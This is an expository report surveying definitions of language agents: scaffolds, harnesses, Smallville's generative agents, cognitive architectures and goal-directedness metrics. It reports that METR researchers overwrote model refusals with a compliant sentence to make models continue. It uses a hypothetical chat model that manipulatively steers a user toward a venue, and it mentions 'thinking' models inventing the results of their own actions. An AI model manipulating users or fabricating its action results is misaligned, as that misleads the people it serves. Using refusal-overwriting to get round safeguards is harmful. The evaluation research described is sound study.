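# What counts as a language agent: scaffolding, agentic behaviour and definitions that require both

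## Language models, scaffolds and agents

A language agent is, roughly, an AI system that pursues goals by means of a large language model, the kind of trained network that underlies chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People have used the term for coding assistants that edit software for hours, research tools that search the web and report their findings, and simulated characters with diaries and daily plans. Authors disagree about what makes a system a language agent. Some look for software that developers have built around the model. Others look at behaviour, and ask whether the system pursues a goal and changes course when something gets in the way. Still others require both, and require that the system pursue its goal through that software. The choice of definition determines which systems are covered by safety claims, tests and draft rules about language agents.

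### One call to a language model

A language model takes text as input and produces text as output. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes a single model call in Codex, OpenAI's coding system. Software first converts the prompt (the input text) into tokens, integers that each stand for an entry in the model's vocabulary. The network then produces new tokens one at a time, and software converts them back into text. Formally, the output *y* is sampled from a probability distribution *M*(*x*) that depends on the prompt *x* and on the network's weights, the numbers fixed by training.

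Calling the model does not change its weights, so a second call with the same prompt and settings draws from the same distribution, whatever the first call produced. Programmers call such a function stateless. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts AI models, describes the model as having no memory between calls and no loop, and as stopping after it answers one prompt. Providers store some computation from earlier calls and reuse it to save time, but this adds no information, and as Bolin explains, it works only where a new prompt begins with exactly the same text as an old one.

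A chatbot can refer back to earlier messages because the chat application sends the whole conversation again with each new message. According to *Using the Messages API*, Anthropic's documentation for developers who build on Claude, requests are stateless by default and the developer supplies the full history with each one. A beta feature lets Anthropic's servers hold the conversation instead, until five minutes after the last request. This changes where the conversation is stored, but the network itself still retains nothing between requests.

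The history is only text, so other people can write it. According to Anthropic's documentation, the earlier "assistant" messages in a request need not have come from Claude. Researchers at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, used this in an early study of language agents, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023). Whenever a model refused a task, a human overseer replaced a sentence such as "I cannot complete this task" with "I will make a plan to accomplish this task" and let the model continue. This usually ended the refusals, and the model had no other record of its past to check the edit against.

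### From single calls to a loop

A model that answers once and stops cannot book a room or fix a bug. To make it take a series of actions, a developer writes a program that calls the model repeatedly and carries out the actions specified in its outputs. Kinniment and colleagues described this basic structure in 2023, and Bolin's January 2026 account of Codex describes a similar one. His running example is a user who wants an architecture diagram added to a project's README file.

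The program first assembles a prompt. For Codex, this contains general instructions, a list of tools with their descriptions and argument formats, a note on which folders the system may write to, the current directory and, last, the user's request. The program sends the prompt to the model, which returns some reasoning and a tool call. The tool call is a request, in an agreed format, to run a command that prints the README, but the command has not run yet.

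Next comes parsing, in which the program reads the output and works out whether it holds a tool call or a final message to the user. METR's program of 2023 had to pick the intended action out of the model's text, whereas current interfaces often deliver tool calls as separate items. The program then runs the command, in some set-ups only after a person has approved it. It appends both the request and the result to the end of the prompt, and sends the lengthened prompt to the model as a fresh call. If *x*ₜ is the prompt at step *t*, *y*ₜ the model's output and *o*ₜ the result of the tool call, then the next prompt is simply the three joined together:

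*x*ₜ₊₁ = *x*ₜ + *y*ₜ + *o*ₜ

The cycle repeats until the model outputs only a message, such as confirmation that the diagram is in place, and no tool call. Control then returns to the user. If the user replies that the diagram lacks the bike shed, the program appends that reply too and starts the cycle again.

The prompt cannot grow forever, because every model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens that one call can take in and put out. Codex may make hundreds of tool calls in response to one message, and once the history passes a certain length, the program replaces it with a shorter version. The simplest of METR's programs dropped the earliest actions instead. In either design, the information available to the model at a late step depends on what the surrounding program has kept.

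Scaffolds vary widely in size. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding systems, puts the core of one of them, mini-SWE-agent, at 100 lines of Python, while Claude Code is a full product with its own interface, permission system and plugins. Scaffolds also affect results. In *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) cite a comparison on 50 programming tasks in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one scaffold and 12% in another. That is a difference of only five tasks, and the comparison did not hold computing effort equal.

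### Scaffold or harness

Engineers call the program around a model a scaffold or a harness, but they don't agree on how the two terms differ. Kinniment and colleagues called the whole program a scaffolding program, while Bolin calls it the harness. Hugging Face reports a narrow usage in which scaffolding covers what the model works from (its instructions, the tool descriptions, the rules for parsing its output and the management of its context) and the harness calls the model, handles tool calls and decides when to stop. In a broader usage, the harness is everything except the model. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, also distinguishes the two terms but divides the program differently. Its harness runs the loop and translates outputs into actions, and its scaffold supplies extras such as tools, memory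 and planning modules. Parsing thus seems to belong to the scaffold in the narrow usage Hugging Face reports, but to the harness in the Australian report.

Gertler and colleagues also discuss a distinction based on time, in which developers assemble the scaffold before the system runs and the harness then executes it. They abandon this distinction because running systems keep rebuilding their prompts and tool lists, so the two phases overlap. *Harness Engineering* treats "scaffold" and "harness" as near-synonyms in practice. Another drawback of "harness" is that it has older meanings, which de Macedo (2026) traces from software testing to machine learning in *What makes a harness a harness*. In machine learning, an evaluation harness is a program that runs a finished system through a set of tasks and scores it, so it goes around a whole agent rather than around a model, as an agent harness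 does.

This report uses "scaffold" for the software around a language model that prompts it, stores information for it, carries out its tool calls and feeds back the results. "Harness" mostly refers to all or part of the same thing. The term excludes changes to the network itself, such as further training. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, typically excludes them too, but it also offers a much wider definition that covers any structure that calls a language model as a subroutine, which would include even the plainest chat window.

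### What people mean by an agent

The word "agent" is older than language models and much broader. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) collected definitions from AI, robotics and theoretical biology. Russell and Norvig's AI textbook defined an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. Maes defined it as a system that tries to fulfil goals in a complex, changing environment. Barandiaran and colleagues found that, in these and similar definitions, an agent is distinct from its surroundings, acts in them by itself, and does so according to some goal or norm. A bacterium moving up a sugar gradient is a standard example, as *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024) notes.

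Barandiaran and colleagues make the first condition much stricter. In their view, an agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings, as a living cell does by maintaining itself. An ordinary robot counts as one thing largely because its designers and observers find it useful to treat it that way. The minimal version is enough to begin comparing language agents.

Even that version doesn't determine whether a particular system is an agent until someone makes further choices. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) adds a fourth condition, that the system adapts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of the goal, and applies the definition to a thermostat. An observer can draw the thermostat's boundary in several places. Without a principle that separates meaningful goals from trivial ones, the observer can also credit a broken thermostat that always gives 20 degrees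 with the goal of 20 degrees, or a rock with the goal of rolling downhill. The paper concludes that every attribution of agency is relative to choices like these, though its argument is philosophical and includes no formal proof. The point about boundaries also applies to language models, since an observer can draw the line around the network alone or around the network together with its scaffold.

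Systems that only chat are a difficult case, because they affect the world only through what people do with their words. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) divides agency in chat into components that include intention, execution and adaptation. Here, "agentic behaviour" has a similar meaning, namely behaviour that pursues a goal over several steps and adjusts when circumstances change. "Goal" and "plan" are used in a weak sense. When Reid and colleagues write that an agent plans, they mean that it produces outputs people would associate with planning if a human had produced them, and they make no claim about understanding or intent.

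Nobody has turned the common core into an agreed definition for AI systems. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) compare the definitions of two leading companies. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic as "systems where LLMs dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". A system with almost any internal design could meet OpenAI's definition if it completed the task without help, whereas Anthropic's definition concerns what controls the steps. Engineering texts tend to define agents by their parts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the equation "Agentic LLM = LLM + Harness", and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the harness as what turns a "stateless text-completion engine" into a goal-directed agent. Singapore's framework for agentic AI, quoted in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*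 (2026), states that "there is no consensus on what defines an agent" and instead lists common features: some independent planning and action, over multiple steps, towards a goal that a user has set.

### Six party planners

Definitions this loose are easier to compare using the same set of examples. The six imaginary systems below all relate to organising a party, and all could run on the same language model.

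1. A user asks a bare model for a party plan. In a single call the model produces one, with a menu, a timetable and a shopping list. Nothing more happens unless the user acts on it.

2. A developer writes a program that calls the model to draft an invitation, calls it again to adapt the draft to each guest, and then sends the emails. This is a workflow, a system in which code written in advance, and not the model, fixes the order of the steps. If the venue cancels halfway through, the invitations still go out.

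3. A program runs the loop described above and offers the model tools for email, web search and a calendar. The model's outputs settle which tool comes next and when the job is finished. When a venue replies that it has no free dates, the next output may be a search for another venue.

4. The same model runs in the same loop, and the program also keeps a store of sentences that serve as beliefs, goals and plans: that the garden holds forty people, that the party should take place before the end of June, that three quotes should come in before any booking. The program feeds these back to the model in later prompts, updates them as things change, and the model's next actions follow from them. "Generative agents", simulated characters whose memories and plans a program stores as text, work in a comparable way.

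5. A model has all the equipment of case 4. A user chats with it about where to hold the party, and over many messages its replies steer the user towards a particular boathouse. They praise the boathouse, find fault with the alternatives, and bring up a new argument whenever the user hesitates. The model makes no tool calls, and the stored beliefs, goals and plans have no influence on the replies. If someone removed the equipment, the steering would go on as before.

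6. A model has only a chat window, and its replies steer the user towards the boathouse just as in case 5.

In case 6, a model that retains nothing between calls can keep up a campaign over twenty messages because the chat window sends the transcript back with every new message. The transcript includes the model's earlier praise of the boathouse, so the model can continue in the same direction even though no file lists the boathouse as a goal. On the widest reading of "scaffold", the chat window would therefore count as a thin one. The table below counts it as none, because it offers no tools, stores no goals or plans apart from the transcript, and stays idle until the user writes. On the wide reading, case 6 would move down a row.

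| | No agentic behaviour | Agentic behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| **No scaffold** | Case 1 (plan on request) | Case 6 (steering through a chat window) |
| **Scaffold** | Case 2 (fixed workflow) | Case 3 (loop with tools), case 4 (loop with stored beliefs, goals and plans), case 5 (steering that makes no use of the equipment) |

Cases 4 and 5 look alike in the table, which records how the systems are built and how they behave. They differ in whether the stored sentences affect what the system does. If someone changed the date of the party in the store overnight, the system's next emails in case 4 would ask about the new date, while the user in case 5 would find the same arguments for the boathouse in the morning. An investigator might not be able to tell this from a log of the prompts, since the stored goals and plans could appear in every prompt in both cases. The investigator would have to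 alter or remove them and watch what happened.

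## Defining a language agent by how it is built

Case 4, the party planner with a store of beliefs, goals and plans, closely matches a definition that the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini proposed in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023). They describe a language agent as a large language model plus one or more files of ordinary sentences. Some of the sentences serve as the agent's beliefs, others as its desires, plans or observations. A program has the model summarise what the agent observes and adds the summary to the beliefs. It then calls the model again to form a plan based on the stored beliefs and desires.

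A sentence counts as a belief or a desire because of its functional role, meaning what it does in the system. If the program gives the model the sentence "The party takes place before the end of June" as a fact, the resulting plan might include sun cream and cold drinks. If the program gives it the same sentence as a goal, the plan might begin with a search for free dates. According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, the program determines a sentence's role by specifying how the model processes it. This makes their definition architectural, and it seems that someone could apply it by reading the code, without watching the system run.

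The definition doesn't require real beliefs or desires, and the paper's argument needs only systems that behave as though they had them. In a later paper, *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that language agents can have real beliefs and desires on most of the theories of mind they consider. If they do, the best candidate for an agent's belief that the garden holds forty people is a sentence to that effect in its memory, together with the dispositions to speak and act that go with such a belief.

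### The generative agents of Smallville

Both papers use *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) as their main example. It describes a simulated town, Smallville, with 25 characters who cook breakfast, go to work and talk to each other. All the characters ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each began as a one-paragraph description, which the program split into phrases and stored as the character's first memories. A pharmacist's first memories included that he loved to help people and that he knew one of his neighbours well.

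The program keeps these memories in a list, the memory stream. Each entry holds a sentence, the time of its creation and the time when the program last retrieved it. As the simulation runs, the program adds observations, such as that the refrigerator is empty. The list soon becomes too long for the model's context window, so the program has to choose which memories to include in a prompt. It gives each memory a score:

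score = recency + importance + relevance

The program multiplies a memory's recency score by 0.995 for every hour of game time since the memory was last retrieved, which leaves about 89% of the score after a day. The model rates each new memory's importance from 1 to 10, and it gave cleaning up a room a 2 and asking a crush out on a date an 8. The program measures relevance by representing the memory and the current situation as lists of numbers and checking how closely the lists point in the same direction. It rescales all three scores to run from 0 to 1, weights them equally, and includes as many of the highest-scoring memories as fit in the prompt.

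The program starts a step that Park and colleagues call reflection when the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, which happens two or three times per game day. It sends the model the 100 latest memories and requests the three most salient questions that those memories could answer. It then retrieves memories that bear on each question and prompts the model for general conclusions, with the numbers of the memories that support them. One such conclusion was that Klaus, a student who had been reading and writing about gentrification, was dedicated to his research. The program stores the conclusions in the memory stream too, so later reflections can build on them.

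Reflection changed some of the characters' answers. When a user asked Klaus which acquaintance he would choose to spend an hour with, he picked a dorm neighbour he often passed but hardly knew if he had no reflections, and Maria, who also did research, if he had them.

The program also needs plans to keep a character's actions consistent over the day. When the model only picked a plausible action for each moment, Klaus had lunch at 12, again at 12:30 and again at 1. The program has the model outline each day in five to eight parts, then divide these into hour-long blocks and finally into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. It stores the plan with the character's other memories. At each time step, the program sends the model new observations and prompts it to decide whether the character should continue with the plan or react. If the character should react, the model rewrites the plan from that point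 on. When a user set the stove of Isabella, a café worker, to "burning", she turned it off and made breakfast again.

Isabella also started with the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party. She invited friends and customers as she met them and spent the previous afternoon decorating the café, and five characters came. (*AI Wellbeing* says she invited every resident of the town, which is more than Park and colleagues report.) The system stored her intention in memory as a sentence and then made plans to fulfil it, which is what Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini mean by a sentence that serves as a desire. Park and colleagues found that the characters became less believable without parts of this memory, but they don't claim to have built real agents. In a footnote they compare the characters to animated Disney figures, whose behaviour is believable without implying "genuine agency".

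### Which components are essential

How closely a system must resemble Smallville is less clear. In their first paper, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini list three further examples of language agents: AutoGPT and BabyAGI, two open-source programs from 2023 that work through tasks towards a goal set by the user, and Voyager, which plays the computer game Minecraft. *AI Wellbeing* instead calls these "potential examples" and, unless it says otherwise, uses the term only for systems with architectures "very similar" to Smallville's. Voyager fits the first paper's looser usage better, because its long-term memory holds code for skills such as fighting a zombie, whereas the Smallville characters' memories are sentences about their lives.

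*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) offers a broader account. It starts from an older tradition in AI, in which researchers built agents from rules that pair a condition with an action. A thermostat's rule, for example, might be to turn on the furnace if it is off and the temperature is below 70 degrees. A cognitive architecture is the structure around such rules, including several kinds of memory and a procedure for choosing which rule to apply. Sumers and colleagues propose a similar structure around a language model, and describe each agent by its memory, possible actions and way of choosing among them.

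In their scheme, working memory holds what the agent needs at the moment, such as its current goals. Long-term memory can hold past events, facts and skills, and the skills include the agent's code and the model's weights. The agent can act on the outside world, for example by moving a robot arm or talking to a person. It can also act on its own memory by retrieving something, reasoning about it or storing something new. In each cycle of the decision procedure, the agent proposes one or more actions, evaluates them if there are several, carries one out and takes in the result.

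The scheme also needs a boundary between memory and the outside world, which Sumers and colleagues draw mainly by whether the agent controls the information. Wikipedia belongs to the environment because other people can change it, but an offline copy that only the agent can edit may count as memory. By the same test, the party planner's private notes would be part of the agent, while a calendar that the guests can edit would be part of the environment.

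Most of these components are optional. SayCan, a kitchen robot that Sumers and colleagues include among language agents, has no record of past events and no separate reasoning step. It chooses among 551 fixed skills by combining the language model's scores with learned estimates of each skill's value. ReAct, a system that alternates between reasoning and actions such as looking something up on Wikipedia, has no long-term memory of facts or events. Both systems have a feedback loop in which the model's output leads to an action and the result can affect the next output. Sumers and colleagues use a narrower term, "cognitive language agents", for systems that also use the model to manage their internal state through reasoning and learning.

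Seth Herd, who spent some twenty years studying how the brain controls thought and decisions, based his list on what a bare model lacks. In *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures*, Herd (2023) points out that a chatbot's user supplies the goal, judges the answer and decides what to try next. AutoGPT automates much of this. The user enters a goal, a scripted prompt has the model break it into subgoals, and each subgoal leads to an action. Another call to the model then checks whether the action succeeded, and the program either tries again or moves on. Herd calls this kind of self-direction executive function. His list also includes a memory for past events, more elaborate procedures for important decisions, and systems for perception and action.

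Herd presents most of these as capacities that developers can add and improve, and he describes his definition as broad. In a shorter statement in *Language model cognitive architecture* (Herd 2024), he mentions only a language model combined with other components that make the whole system goal-directed and extend the model's abilities. Herd therefore requires goal-directedness, Sumers and colleagues require the loop, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini require the stored sentences.

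Sumers and colleagues would count case 3, the loop with tools but no separate store of goals, because it has the same structure as ReAct, and Herd probably would too. Whether it meets Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's definition depends on what counts as a file of sentences. The program keeps a growing prompt, in which the user's request works much like a desire and the venue's reply like an observation. Case 3 qualifies if that prompt is enough, but not if a language agent must be very similar to a character in Smallville, which has separate routines for retrieval, reflection and planning.

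Lists of components also become outdated quickly. In 2023 Herd wrote that a bare model gets a single pass through the network to make a decision and can't stop to think. Developers have since trained models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. In *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents*, Liu, Arumugam and colleagues (2026) describe an agent's design as a graph, with models and tools as points and arrows showing where text passes between them. In their notation, a reasoning model such as OpenAI's o1 is a graph with a single point. Some of the work that Herd assigned to the surrounding program now happens inside one call to the model. A definition that requires a separate component for deliberation would therefore exclude systems that deliberate without one.

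### Models trained to act as agents

In an online comment on Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's first paper, one reader said they expected developers to train models to behave agentically through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model's weights towards outputs that people prefer. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini replied that a model trained this way and left to operate alone would be quite different from a language agent. They pointed to the architecture of Smallville and added that storing memories in natural language is part of what makes something a language agent.

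The definition requires a stored sentence that serves as a desire. A trained model might pursue goals very effectively, but it doesn't meet this requirement if its tendency to pursue them comes from its weights. One reader saw less of a difference, because such a model could also receive information from memory in its prompt and would then resemble any other agent with an external memory.

The exclusion is also hard to apply, because even a trained model needs a program to carry out its tool calls. The excluded system is presumably a trained model in a very simple loop, which would be case 3 with a model trained for the job. Developers can also combine the two approaches. Liu and colleagues report that most language agents rely on prompts and a scaffold around a general-purpose model, but that some designs add further training. A system with both a trained tendency and a file of goals would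 satisfy the definition even if the training influenced its behaviour far more than the file did.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could accept a narrow definition because they were arguing that one kind of architecture is safer than others. As they noted, less safe systems outside that category don't refute the argument. The narrowness matters more to anyone who wants to know how many actual systems the argument covers.

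### Scaffolds that add no agency

On all of these accounts, a language agent needs more than software around a model. Fowler (2023), in *Scaffolded LLMs*, gives the example of a program that adds the words "Let's think step by step" to each question before sending it to the model. This makes the model more likely to write out intermediate reasoning, which can improve the answer. But the program stores no goals, observes nothing, and stops once the model answers.

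Longer scaffolds can fall short in the same way. In self-critique, a technique that Sumers and colleagues discuss, a program has the model answer a question *Q*, criticise its answer *A*, and then use the criticism *C* to write a better answer:

*Q* → *Q A* → *Q A C* → *Q A C A*

Each arrow is a call to the model, and each output affects the next. However, the programmer fixed the sequence in advance, and the model receives no outside input after the question. Sumers and colleagues contrast such chains with language agents, which place the model in a feedback loop with an environment.

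Case 2, the program that writes and sends invitations, is such a chain with real effects at the end. It may even have something like beliefs. If the guest list says that Anna is vegetarian, the program can pass this on to the model, which might then mention a vegetarian dish in her invitation. But none of the program's stored sentences serves as a desire that the model plans to satisfy, so Case 2 fails Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's definition. It also lacks the feedback loop that Sumers and colleagues describe, because the model receives no information about what happens afterwards, such as the venue cancelling.

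The fixed order of steps alone does not explain this result, because code written in advance also fixes much of the order in Smallville. The program there retrieves memories by a set formula, starts a reflection when the ratings pass 150 and requests a new plan every day. Sumers and colleagues also have program code set the sequence of retrieval and reasoning within each cycle. The difference is that in Smallville the model's outputs determine what the characters do next, and new observations can change those outputs. Anthropic's definition requires models to direct their own processes, so it fits awkwardly with Smallville, the system that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini took as their template.

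An architectural definition therefore has to separate scaffolds that support agency from those that don't. Counting components isn't enough, because a file could hold a shopping list or a goal, and a loop could check the weather every hour for no purpose. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini address this by referring to functional roles, so their answer depends heavily on whether the program really determines those roles.

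### Stored text that means the opposite of what it says

Another reader concluded that text inside a language agent need not mean what the English words mean. BabyAGI, for example, keeps its tasks in a list. Suppose a developer alters the program so that it stores the opposite of every task and reverses each one before passing it to the model. The model receives the original tasks and the system works as before, but anyone who reads the stored list will be misled.

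The authors agreed, but denied that this damaged their account. They had claimed that each architecture fixes what its stored sentences do, not that every architecture gives them their usual meaning. An investigator who knows the architecture can therefore work out a translation. The translation leaves every sentence unchanged in an ordinary system. In the altered BabyAGI, the stored sentence "Do not write a poem about existential risk" amounts to a plan to write the poem, so the investigator only has to reverse it.

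This answer works well when the reversal happens in the program, where an investigator can read it. It works less well if the model itself responds to a sentence in an unexpected way, because an investigator can't see that in the code around the model. Fowler points to "glitch tokens", odd strings of text that made some GPT-3 family models respond strangely and unpredictably. Those strings are very different from ordinary sentences about goals, and Fowler is unsure how serious such problems would be in practice.

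Still, the example shows that a sentence's role depends on both the program and the model. The program controls when the sentence appears in a prompt and what instructions surround it, while the model's training determines how the sentence affects the output. In case 4, the program can include "Get three quotes before booking" in every request for a plan, but it can't guarantee that the plan will include three quotes.

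### A system that never pursues anything

In the extreme case, the stored sentences have no effect on what the system does. Suppose the model in case 4 responds to every request for a plan with a remark about parties. The program files the remark under plans, finds no action to carry out, and begins the next cycle. All the components are present and connected as the developer intended, but the system never sends an invitation. Fowler calls such a system a "broken language agent" and doesn't count it as a language agent.

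Whether the system meets Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's definition depends on what gives a sentence its role. If the role is whatever the developer designed the sentence to do, the system qualifies, even though its sentences don't work as designed. If a sentence serves as a desire only when it tends to produce plans to fulfil it, the system has no desires and doesn't qualify. The second reading fits their work better. *AI Wellbeing* connects desires with dispositions to act in ways that would bring about what the agent desires, and a system that only makes remarks about parties has no such dispositions.

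But on the second reading, identifying a language agent requires knowing how its model responds as well as what code it runs. Two systems could run the same program on different models, and only one of them might qualify, because only one model turns stored goals into plans. The system need not be doing anything yet, since a disposition can exist before anything triggers it. A newly installed party planner with an empty list of goals would count as a language agent if it would start looking for venues once somebody added a party to the list.

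## Defining an agent by what it does

Behavioural definitions classify a system by what it does, or by what it would do in other circumstances, regardless of how developers built it. Someone who watched a system answer every request for a plan with a remark about parties would have no reason to call it an agent. The same observer might well call case 6 an agent, because the chat window's replies keep steering the user towards the boathouse, even though the system has no stored goals and no tools.

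### Language agents without scaffolds

An earlier definition of "language agent" required no scaffold. In *Alignment of Language Agents*, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) defined language agents as "machine learning systems whose actions are restricted to give natural language text-output only". They contrasted these with delegate agents, such as cleaning robots, which act on a person's behalf, often in the physical world. Their examples of language agents were bare language models such as GPT-3 and programs trained to play text-based games.

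This definition concerns a system's output channel. It doesn't require memory, a loop or even a goal, since Kenton and colleagues left open whether the systems of their day had intentions. Cases 1 and 6 both qualify, because they only produce text for a person to read. Case 3, the loop with tools, is less clear, because the model also produces text but a program turns some of it into emails and bookings. Kenton and colleagues admitted that the distinction is fuzzy, because a developer could connect a model's output to machinery. They also described language agents as acting through text communication with a human, and a system that books a venue by itself does more than that. The 2021 definition may therefore exclude the typical language agent of the later literature, even though it includes the bare model that later authors leave out.

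The paper aimed to correct an impression that text-only systems could do little harm. It discussed deceptive and manipulative language, which is the worry in case 6, and the possibility that a sufficiently intelligent system could persuade people to give it more direct means of acting. But an observer needs some way of attributing aims to a system before saying that it manipulates someone. Kenton and colleagues pointed out that asking the system is not enough, because nobody knows whether to trust the answer. When they discussed formal models of an agent's incentives, they relied on an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

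### The intentional stance

Dennett, as summarised by Abel and colleagues, distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do: from its physical properties (the physical stance), from how it is meant to work (the design stance), and from its beliefs and desires (the intentional stance).

Suppose an observer wants to predict what the party planner in case 3 will do after a venue turns it down. From the physical stance, the observer would have to track the electrical state of thousands of chips. From the design stance, they could read the code and predict that the program will add the venue's reply to the prompt and call the model again. That prediction is correct but leaves open what the model will produce. From the intentional stance, they would assume that the system wants a venue and believes this one is unavailable, and predict, probably correctly, that it will look for another.

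On Dennett's view, an observer is justified in attributing a goal to a system to the extent that doing so helps to predict its behaviour. The goal need not correspond to a sentence in a file or an identifiable part of the network, so the approach applies equally to the file-keeping planner in case 4 and the chat window in case 6.

How well the stance works for language models is partly an empirical question. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that attributing beliefs to highly capable models predicts their behaviour well, but did not necessarily do so for early models. The paper adds that a sceptic could accept all its results and still deny that the models believe anything. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) also finds the stance helpful in practice, but warns that a model's apparent beliefs change easily with context, so it is harder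 to attribute beliefs to models than to humans or animals.

### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

"Helps to predict" is vague. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) quantifies it with maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures how much better an observer predicts a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by assuming that it chooses at random.

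For example, a party planner might repeatedly choose between two venues, one free and one fully booked. It can see both calendars and picks the free venue 90% of the time. An observer first decides which variables matter: what the system observes (the calendars), what it decides (the venue) and the outcome its supposed goal concerns (whether the party has a place to go). The observer then assigns a utility to each outcome, say +1 if the party has a venue and −1 if it doesn't.

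The next step is to work out what behaviour the goal predicts. If the observer assumed perfect pursuit of the goal, the wrong venue would have a probability of zero and a single mistake would refute the hypothesis. MacDermott and colleagues therefore allow for every level of competence, and at each level they assume that the system is otherwise as random as possible. ("Entropy" in the measure's name is a mathematical term for this randomness.) For a single decision, the predicted probability of option *d* is

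*p*(*d*) = exp(*β* × *U*(*d*)) / Σ exp(*β* × *U*(*d*′))

where *U*(*d*) is the utility to expect from option *d* in the situation at hand and the sum runs over all the options *d*′. The number *β* stands for competence. If it is 0, all options are equally likely. As it grows, the best option becomes nearly certain, and if it is negative, the system favours the worse options.

The measure compares these predictions with random choice:

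MEG = max E[Σ (ln *p*(*D*) − ln(1/*n*))]

Here *D* is the option the system chooses, *n* is the number of options, and the sum runs over all its decisions. E is the average over the system's actual behaviour, and "max" means that the observer uses the level of competence that best predicts that behaviour. When the system makes several decisions in a row, the utilities also have to reflect later choices, and the paper gives an algorithm for this.

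For the planner that is right 90% of the time, the best value of *β* is about 1.1, which gives predicted probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The score is then

0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.325 + 0.693 ≈ 0.37

The score is measured in nats, units of information based on natural logarithms. A planner that chose at random would score 0, and one that always picked the free venue would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. In the paper's example, a mouse that moves towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, about half what it would score at 90%.

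A planner that picked the booked venue 90% of the time would also score 0.37, because consistent failure is as hard to explain by chance as consistent success. This seems odd for a measure of goal pursuit, and MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such systems negative scores instead.

Scores add up over decisions, so ten separate choices like the planner's would give about 3.7 nats. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the total as the amount of evidence that a system is goal-directed rather than random. Success at an easy task provides little such evidence. In one of their experiments, an agent had to reach a goal square on a small simulated grid without falling off a cliff. When they enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four, optimal agents scored lower because more ways of behaving led to success.

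If the observer doesn't know which goal to test, the method searches through many possible utility functions and takes the highest score. The choice of outcome variables is then crucial, because any system that always responds the same way to the same input fits perfectly with the goal of producing exactly those responses. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that measuring a language model against its own text would reveal little. An observer has to look at something the text affects, such as the venue the user ends up booking.

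Computing the score for a language agent requires running alternative policies (rules for choosing actions) in the same environment, so a log of past behaviour isn't enough. The computation may also be infeasible for large problems, and the paper's experiments used only the small grid.

### Having an ability and using it

A low score on this measure could have two explanations. The planner may not be pursuing a venue, or it may be pursuing one and misreading the calendars. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They defined goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measured it as

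GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

with each result averaged over many attempts. A score of 1 means that the model made full use of its abilities, however weak they are, and 0 means that it did no better than chance.

Their tasks involved simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. In one, the model had to choose two blocks from a set of three to five and build the tallest possible tower. It could measure any block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a typical error of 10%, so a careful builder would measure every block several times. The researchers tested how well the model could measure by giving it a separate task where it only had to estimate one block's height. They then simulated the towers it would have built if it had made full use of that ability. If random pairs averaged 15 cm, the simulated towers 18 cm and the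 model's actual towers 17 cm, its score would be (17 − 15)/(18 − 15), or 2/3.

The other tasks required the model to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, first on paper, then by moving the blocks, and finally without knowing the blocks' heights in advance. When the model had to move the blocks, the program replaced 20% of the model's actions with random ones and sometimes inserted irrelevant passages from Wikipedia.

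Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then built a poor pair of towers without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified set of towers but did no better than other models when they also had to decide what to build.

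The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but encouragement didn't close the gap.

These results depend on the assumption that a model tries its best on the short tasks. If it holds back there too, the test underestimates its abilities and overestimates its goal-directedness. The test also covers only the goal in the prompt. If developers trained a model to keep its answers short, for instance, it could be pursuing that goal efficiently when it stops measuring early. All eight models are also old, and the paper left out "thinking" models because they often invented the results of their own actions.

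Everitt and colleagues describe their models as having no scaffold, but a program carried out the models' actions and sent back the results. The set-up was therefore closer to case 3 than to case 6.

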